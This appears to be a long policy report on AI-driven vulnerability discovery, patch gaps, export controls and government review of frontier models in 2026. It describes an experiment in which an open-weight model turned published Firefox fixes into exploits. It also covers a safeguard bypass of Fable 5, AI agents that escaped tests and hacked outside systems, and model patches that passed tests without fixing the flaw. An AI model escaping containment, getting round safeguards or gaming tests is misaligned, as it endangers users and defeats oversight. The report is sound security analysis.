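| OpenAI with GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | 1,724 reproduced in Linux | Working exploits for 948 | Patches generated for 948; OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly |

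None of these totals measures how many machines have the fix installed. Mozilla's 271 comes closest, because Firefox normally updates itself, so most users had the fixes soon after Mozilla shipped them.

The Glasswing total is much harder to interpret. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues still gave it as "more than 10,000", although the partners had worked for almost four more months and about 150 organisations had joined, so the number of flaws found is surely out of date. The number fixed matters more. At the median pace in Lbath and colleagues' records, maintainers would have fixed half of the flaws reported on 2 June by a date between 6 and 29 September. Large companies that scan their own code can probably go faster, since they don't have to persuade anyone else to act, while volunteers may be slower.

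Firefox is close to the best case for a quick repair because Mozilla writes the code, checks the findings and delivers the update to users without waiting for another organisation. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) notes that OpenAI also suggested fixes for the 81 later flaws.

Linux fixes pass through a much longer chain. After the kernel's maintainers accept a patch, the companies that distribute versions of Linux have to adopt it, and makers of phones, routers and industrial equipment may have to build their own updates. This is the "upstream" gap that Willis described. Some of the 948 flaws will probably remain on such devices for years, however quickly the maintainers accept patches.

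OpenAI already had a large backlog before the November run. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel, three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. Google had fixed a flaw that the model found in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair the rest. OpenAI didn't name the kernel, so adding the 400 to the 948 might count some flaws twice.

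### Maintainers' time and machine-written patches

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the work of open-source maintainers. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits review the findings of OpenAI's models before maintainers see them. The engineers reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and help write patches. OpenAI acknowledges that many maintainers already have to sort through more reports in the same limited time, and that false reports add to the burden.

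Suppose, using invented numbers, that a volunteer has five hours a week for security and receives 50 reports that each take an hour to check. Checking them all takes ten weeks, but Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws will soon be 30 days. If Trail of Bits first removes 30 duplicates and false alarms, checking takes four weeks, which still leaves almost no time to write patches before the deadline. An AI developer that sends many reports to one project therefore has to supply patches too, or send the reports more slowly.

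Developers hope models can write most of these patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes tools that find and repair flaws, and says OpenAI has used its models to generate patches for major browsers, network equipment, FreeBSD and Linux. Google supplies its repair tool CodeMender to Fairwind members. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before they release it.

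The best evidence against relying on this comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in the versions with reduced safeguards for verified defenders, to fix six serious and complex flaws. They varied how accurate and complete the instructions were and how the models worked, from a single attempt to repeated attempts with feedback from a checking tool. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

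Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Some patches also subtly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide the flaw than to fix it.

That conclusion is probably too broad. The six flaws were unusually difficult, many flaws need only a simple correction, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But an overworked maintainer might accept a patch that passes its tests but doesn't fix the cause. Such a patch could leave users worse off than no patch, because an attacker who reads it learns where the flaw is while users believe they are protected. The 948 Linux patches are best thought of as drafts until someone who knows the code has approved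 them.

A correct patch can also leave closely related flaws open. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, counted four major flaws in about 14 days that let ordinary users gain full control of a machine, all variations on one pattern. Its account describes using one of them to take full control inside a container, a closed-off environment for running software, but failing to get from there to the host machine. Organisations can set up barriers like this without waiting for a maintainer, and they may stop attacks that use unreported flaws.

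### Turning published fixes into attacks

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The disguise works only if attackers can't easily tell which changes are security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this disguise with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI wanted to know what an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources could do.

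For each Firefox version, the model got the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day the version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the researchers told it to look for fixes that weren't yet in the stable release and gave it no further help, so it had to recognise the security fixes, choose which flaws to use and build the attack itself. The attack counted as a success if a web page could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

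GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment, so an attacker who started from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit.

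No provider's safeguards stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise they did what a real attacker would do.

The six successes in six attempts are a small sample and aren't independent. All of the attacks on the most recent versions also used a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's normal protections. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

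The two tests measured different things, so GLM-5.3's better-looking result doesn't necessarily mean it is more capable than Mythos Preview, which produced 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic counted how many patches its model could exploit, while GLM-5.3 could choose from all the fixes waiting to ship and needed only one working attack per version. If a model can exploit one fix in ten, an attacker with 20 fixes to choose from has an 88% chance of being able to exploit at least one, assuming the chances are independent.

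Under staged access, defenders can use a restricted model to find many flaws at once, but their fixes also give attackers with weaker models more places to look. The fixes are still worth making, though the defenders' head start helps less if the fixes are public for weeks before users can install them.

### Publishing fixes safely

The most obvious response is to ship faster. Suppose that a project releases an update every T days, that a fix becomes public at a random point in this cycle, and that it ships in the next update. If an attacker needs a days to build an exploit, the average time for which the exploit works before any update is available is:

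$$\frac{(T-a)^2}{2T}\qquad\text{if } a<T$$

The table shows this average time and the share of fixes that an attacker could exploit before they ship. It uses the 48-hour limit and the fastest attempt from the Firefox experiment.

| Updates ship | Attacker needs 2 days | Attacker needs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 93% of fixes, 12.1 days | 98% of fixes, 13.5 days |
| Every week | 71% of fixes, 1.8 days | 93% of fixes, 3.0 days |
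| Every day | No fixes | 50% of fixes, 3 hours |

Moving from four-week updates to weekly ones still lets an attacker exploit most fixes early, but it cuts the average exposure by about four fifths. Firefox and Chrome both now ship updates every week. The calculation underestimates Firefox's exposure, though, because some Firefox fixes evidently wait longer than one release: the experiment used fixes that were already public when a version came out but weren't included in it. The formula also leaves out the time users take to install an update after it ships.

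Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release, and not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. The first suggestion would help Firefox the most, but it would keep fixes from the outsiders whom open-source projects rely on to read and test changes. The 1Password results suggest that machine-written patches need more review than usual. A project could share a fix privately with a few trusted reviewers, although small projects may not have such a group.

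Keeping a fix's source code private doesn't fully protect users who haven't installed the update, because attackers can still work backwards from the update to find the flaw. Mythos Preview did this with Windows without seeing the source code. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same. For now, keeping the source code private probably still slows down attackers who have only open-weight models.

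The shorter disclosure deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November limit how long a software maker can leave a reported flaw unfixed. The patch gap is a separate delay that starts when the fix becomes visible. A 30-day deadline may even give attackers an earlier start if a maintainer rushes a fix into the public source code but doesn't ship it until the next scheduled release. The deadline would work better if makers treated it as the date by which users can install the fix.

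The experiment also supports Silvanovich's decision to publish details without waiting another 30 days after a patch, since an attacker with GLM-5.3 and $1,000 may not need those details. Anthropic's longer wait could still help with software like Chrome, where the same model failed, because a full explanation might give the model a step it missed.

### Black October

In late October 2026, people began calling a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures "Black October". Lambert names PHP2Shell and GitLab as examples. Companies and open-source projects use GitLab to store code and manage changes to it. An attacker who controls a GitLab server may be able to alter software that many other people install.

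GitLab's problems had started the month before, with a flaw that let anyone read files on a GitLab server without logging in. Attackers were using it a day after it became public, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026). *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) then reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added a GitLab flaw, probably the same one, to its list of flaws under attack. CISA gave government agencies three days to install the fix, far less than the usual nine weeks. But CISA lists a flaw only once attackers are using it, so even an agency that met the deadline could have been attacked first.

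In October, GitLab fixed two flaws that each had the maximum severity score of 10 and let an attacker run code on the server. It released fixes on 12 October, but eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned on 22 October that these weren't enough and that administrators had to update again.

An organisation can install an update and remain vulnerable, as happened to Alpine Linux, an open-source project that makes a small version of Linux. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that upgrading GitLab hadn't fixed the project's server, because its copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses, still had the flaw. Anyone who checked only the GitLab version would have thought the server was safe. The Hacker News calls the attack an attempt, while Arghire (2026),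 in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, writes that hackers exploited the flaw. Alpine rebuilt the server, which was sensible whether or not the attack succeeded.

Lambert also mentions the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals at the end of October amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. But cryptocurrency firms have suffered large thefts for years, so this is weak evidence of a change.

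AI may have helped researchers find these flaws, helped attackers exploit them, or both, but the public evidence is mostly timing. One would expect disclosures to rise sharply when thousands of defenders have strong models, and GLM-5.3 had been available to attackers for about two months. Attacks within a day of disclosure are also consistent with AI use, but skilled people sometimes attacked that quickly before models could write exploits.

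The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that a defender finds, reports and fixes raises the count but makes people safer. The strain on the people who respond to attacks, which Lambert notes from a Wall Street Journal report, is more worrying. Lambert sees it as a sign that the system is working, since companies are putting more people and money into repairs. That seems right for large technology companies, but it is less reassuring for a volunteer project like Alpine, which had to deal with an attack on the server where it keeps its code.

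### Weaknesses in cryptography

A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by changing some code. But a weakness in the mathematics behind a type of cryptography affects every program that uses it, even those that implement it perfectly, and the only complete fix is to replace that type of cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. NIST, the US standards agency, designed its post-quantum standards to resist quantum computers. Those standards rest on different mathematics and aren't affected by the weaknesses.

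The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, and they are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They have begun adding safeguards to stop their public and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

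The government had announced the discoveries three days earlier without naming the companies, and its message was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA warned on its own that the discoveries seriously endanger the cryptography that protects sensitive data. The notices could both be accurate if an attack is possible but difficult, or if it mainly endangers secrets that must be kept for many years. Outsiders would need more detail to know whether either explanation is right.

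Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't fit this situation well, because no single maintainer can write a patch and publishing the flaw after 30 days would expose nearly everyone. Anthropic's disclosure policy already makes an exception for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new standards exist, but organisations have to find every place where they use the old cryptography and replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own replacement several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A hospital or a small bank will probably take much longer, since it has fewer engineers and knows less about the problem.

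Keeping the algorithm secret makes more sense here than hiding the details of a shipped software patch, because attackers can use a Firefox fix to see which code to examine. Advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography protects people without identifying a specific weakness, although it does reveal that there is one to find. But the secrecy also prevents organisations from working out which of their systems are most at risk. Bitcoin, for instance, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect it.

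Secrecy may not last long enough for everyone to switch to new cryptography. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same, and the companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, so replacing the cryptography later won't protect those messages.

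The companies haven't said when they will publish the details. Publishing them in the next few months would be dangerous, but until they are published, an organisation that doubts the warning can't check it, so it has less reason to pay for an expensive replacement quickly.

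## What governments can order, test and supply

A developer's government can overrule even a carefully planned release. The main example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone.

### The June export controls

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone that evening.

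Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

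Those letters normally concern particular buyers, but this one covered every non-American, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The connection between a weakness in Fable 5's cyber safeguards and weapons of mass destruction is also not obvious. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on these questions.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The rules can also apply to a developer's customers. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so a company whose sales software calls Fable 5 in the background could break the rules whenever a foreign employee uses it.

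The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards with the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials described the bypass to Anthropic only verbally. According to Anthropic, it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It added that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to the whole industry.

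Anthropic was probably right about this bypass, since it later found in tests that even much weaker models could reproduce the results. But officials couldn't have known that immediately. Anthropic had warned since April that a model like this was dangerous without strong safeguards, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. A pause of a few days to check the report would have been easy to defend.

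The ban on foreigners is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock. The defenders who used it lost a tool because of a weakness in safeguards that didn't apply to them. Anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, which could find the same vulnerabilities.

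Most of the experts quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) were critical of the order. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon, but noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s limits on encryption, had generally failed.

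People suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this proves retaliation. The government asked OpenAI to limit a similar model two weeks later, which suggests that officials' concern about such models was real. But while the order and its reasons stay secret, outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

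Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

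### When a government won't wait for the repair

Releasing a model and repairing its safeguards later works only if the developer can choose whether to keep the model online. In June, the government made that choice instead. Anthropic had to train a better classifier and persuade several agencies that the classifier was good enough, and it couldn't predict how long persuading them would take.

The recall did show an advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic removed both models within hours, which would have been very valuable if the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do.

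However, recalls over minor bypasses encourage developers to block too much. Anthropic's new classifier stopped a technique that had given attackers nothing new, but it also interrupted ordinary coding more often. A developer that expects such recalls may choose to annoy its users rather than risk losing the whole product for three weeks.

Anthropic also has a reason to involve the government earlier, because it promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them test, and tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. In practice, this adds a first stage to the release, in which the only outside users are government testers.

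An agreed scale for jailbreak severity would help governments respond to the next case. Anthropic noted that they have no standard for when to act, and its draft scale from July could supply one. A government could, for instance, demand immediate withdrawal only for jailbreaks rated critical and give the developer a set number of days to fix less serious ones. Under that rule, the Amazon bypass would have led to a repair deadline instead of a recall.

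### Review before release in the United States

The Trump administration already had a plan for reviewing models when it issued the June ban. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the government develops a classified set of cyber tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then:

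- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model
- work with the government to choose those partners

All of this is voluntary. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

The length of the review was one of the main disputes. The draft order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the draft and signed orders, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May after several technology executives reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

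These differences matter because rivals keep working during the review. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind. A review that delays access for everyone outside government without slowing open-weight developers uses up part of that lead before any outside defender has the model.

| Length of review | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
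| 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

A 30-day review is a substantial delay, but could be worthwhile if the testers find a serious weakness. With a four-month lead, a 90-day review would leave defenders about a month, which is less than half the time Landolt and colleagues estimate for finding and patching one flaw. A developer could avoid most of this delay by letting partners start during the review, but the order gives the government access first.

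### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The government first tried this approach in June, before the framework was ready. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

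OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, below its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. The company agreed to a limited preview, which it considered the fastest route to a wide release. It objected to making such previews the normal process because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

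The preview began on 26 June. The Stack's *OpenAI releases 'our strongest model yet'* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but OpenAI executives said they couldn't share how the White House was approving customers. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

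The 13-day delay was long enough for some extra testing and may have improved the safeguards. It was far too short for the 20 partners to repair much software before everyone else got the model.

The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios the administration had given OpenAI the green light. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when and how to release. A few days earlier, Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

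OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the June ban, so fear of a similar ban can't be the only reason it agreed. But any developer that now receives such a request knows what happened to Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the cybersecurity order "voluntary in form". That seems accurate, since a company can refuse the review, but the Commerce Department can still restrict its model afterwards without using the order.

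### A framework that few people have seen

The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contains, who has seen it or when companies will start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

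Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. If the procedure is secret, a small developer can't tell what result would lead to a delay, who decides or how to challenge the decision, and defenders can't plan for when they will get access.

Voluntary testing also misses companies that don't take part. In June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, but Meta had not yet signed an agreement (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models have little reason to join an American programme that gives the NSA early access.

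### Testing in Britain

AISI also tests closed models before release if their developers agree. It advises developers but does not approve releases, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 even though AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Unlike the US government, AISI publishes many of its methods and results. Outside defenders can use its reports on Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight lag to estimate how much time they have, which they couldn't do with a classified test. AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after the developers publish the weights.

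Britain depends heavily on American cooperation for this work. Read literally, the June ban on foreign nationals would have stopped AISI's British staff from testing Fable 5, even though their findings could have helped the US government judge how serious the bypass was.

### Powers over released models

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over models that are already on the market. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

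The Act doesn't require staged access, because developers don't have to wait for approval or give defenders a model first. But the Commission could restrict a model whose safeguards had failed, much as the Commerce Department did in June. It would have to act under a published law that sets out developers' duties in advance, which makes its decisions easier to predict and challenge. They would probably also be slower, which could be a serious problem if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak.

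The Commission has not yet used these powers against a major American developer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. The cases may depend on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, which some lawyers argue covers the escapes. If they are right, the Commission could act over weak safeguards on a public model but not over the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

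The main government measures differ in who has to obey them.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | Formally voluntary | Ended with the public release on 9 July |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary for developers | Framework finished in August |
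| US directives on patching federal systems | Binding on civilian federal agencies | In use |
| US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities | Voluntary | Taking reports since July |
| AISI tests of closed models | Voluntary | In use |
| EU AI Act | Binding on developers that offer models in the EU | Enforceable since August; investigations planned |
| Five Eyes warning | Advice | Issued in June |

### A channel for findings

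Governments also have to help with repairs, whichever way developers release their models. If several organisations search the same software with strong models, maintainers receive the same findings repeatedly. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws a model could find, and that three organisations each find 60 of them independently. (These numbers are invented.) The number of different flaws they find is:

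$$100\times\left(1-0.4^3\right)\approx 94$$

The maintainers would receive 180 reports about 94 flaws, so nearly half the reports would be duplicates. A central clearinghouse could merge duplicates before the maintainers see them, or divide up the searching in advance.

The June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse of this kind within 30 days, with help from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, check reported flaws and tell defenders which to fix first. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that outsiders who find flaws can submit them through a new platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and that the government will also use Mythos and other closed models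 to look for flaws.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, who would run daily operations or how the programme would work with CISA's existing ones. A maintainer who already hears from researchers, companies and CISA might simply get one more source of reports.

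Companies may also hesitate to report their own flaws. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is reasonable, because the Treasury runs Gold Eagle and one of its bureaus supervises national banks. A rule that stopped regulators from using a report against the bank that submitted it, but still required the bank to fix the flaw, would probably bring in more reports.

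A central list of unpatched flaws is also a target for spies and criminals. In late November, an intruder got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, another Treasury bureau. There is no sign that the intruder reached Gold Eagle, but the breach shows why the government needs to explain how it protects these reports.

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising flaws, but did not say how many the programme had received, passed to maintainers or helped to fix. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would still be useful to overloaded maintainers.

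### Repairing public systems and paying maintainers

A government can order its own agencies to install patches faster, which it generally can't do for private companies. The June order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. According to Foxxe Labs' *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Reaches Inflection Point* (2026), CISA issued one on 10 June that tells agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. CISA has since given agencies just three days to fix a GitLab flaw.

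It is not clear that public systems have become much safer. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reports that the CIA and FBI also suffered recent breaches, but does not say that AI played a part in any of them. On 1 December, four financial regulators told Congress that they were being vigilant, citing new security staff, internal audits and a proposed budget increase. Bracken reports no figures on how quickly they install patches. Those figures would be a much better guide to how long a head start government systems need.

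The order also directed CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations need help the most, and a federal directive doesn't bind them. So far, the largest announced support for them has come from companies, including OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidies for its own products.

Maintainers have received even less from the government. An official told CyberScoop that the administration would do everything it could to support the open-source community. But Gold Eagle relies on existing federal resources, and its announcement included no promise of money for maintainers. The order did direct the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but only for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

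This is the wrong priority, because finding flaws is already cheap, but there are too few skilled people to check reports and review patches. If an engineer cost $150,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, $30 million would pay 200 engineers to help maintainers for a year. They would improve security under either approach to release, by helping maintainers fix more flaws during the head start that staged access provides, or by shortening the period of exposure after an immediate release.

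### Warnings and allied access

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agencies called on the whole of society to respond. Their estimate of the timing was about right, since GLM-5.3 came out in August.

A government warning can help a security manager get money from a reluctant board. It helps a small utility much less if nobody there knows which systems to repair first or has time to do it. Governments can make warnings more useful by including a short list of actions and offering staff to help carry them out.

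The warning also came out while the US ban was still keeping citizens of the other four countries from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so their defenders were told to act urgently when they couldn't use the newest tools. The ban didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners who had Mythos Preview could presumably still use it.

Foreign defenders also waited longer when access returned. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing when its international partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Similarly, some international partners were due to join OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 a week after the first group.

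This order is understandable if the United States is worried about theft, since it can supervise domestic users more easily. But it also leaves Americans exposed, because American companies use software maintained abroad, and an attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier may be able to reach its American customers. Allied governments could vet their own defenders and agree in advance that a suspension will not automatically cut them off. The US government has not announced such an agreement.

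### Agencies that both defend and attack

The NSA wants software makers to fix flaws because it helps protect American military and intelligence systems, but it may want the same flaws left open so that it can break into foreign ones. A model that finds zero-days makes this conflict much more frequent.

The June order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and lets the government have those models up to 30 days before outside defenders. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes someone asking what the government proposes to do with a model during that time. The order says only that access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements, including some on use. An agency with a model as capable as Astra could build many exploits in 30 days.

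No public evidence shows that an agency has used early access in this way, but the public can't check because the framework that would contain any limits is secret. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA must pass on the flaws it finds during a review, or whether it may keep flaws that others report to Gold Eagle.

The NSA developed a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, which hackers obtained and published in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it when the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread worldwide and disrupt British hospitals. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, those hospitals would have had much longer to update.

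The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government raise the same problem, because an intelligence agency could use them to read other countries' messages and would benefit if those countries were slow to switch to newer cryptography. The NSA publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to switch faster, so it has at least not hidden the danger to protect an advantage.

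The government could reduce the conflict by having CAISI, which has no espionage role, hold the models during a review. The NSA could still help design the tests and interpret the results. A stricter rule would require testers to report every new flaw to the software's maintainer. Intelligence agencies would lose some opportunities, but developers and foreign governments would have more reason to trust the review.

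The Pentagon has a further conflict in Anthropic's case because it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but Insurance Journal notes that the agency kept working with Anthropic despite the dispute, which suggests that it values the company's models. Even so, the NSA is a poor choice to decide alone whether an Anthropic competitor's model needs less scrutiny.

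### Whether staging should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory staging is that a careful developer otherwise loses customers to a careless one. If every developer had to give defenders a dangerous model first, none would gain an advantage by skipping that stage. Anthropic wants rules that are "applied equally across frontier model developers" and has said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The argument may be sound even though Anthropic would benefit commercially if competitors had to adopt practices it already follows.

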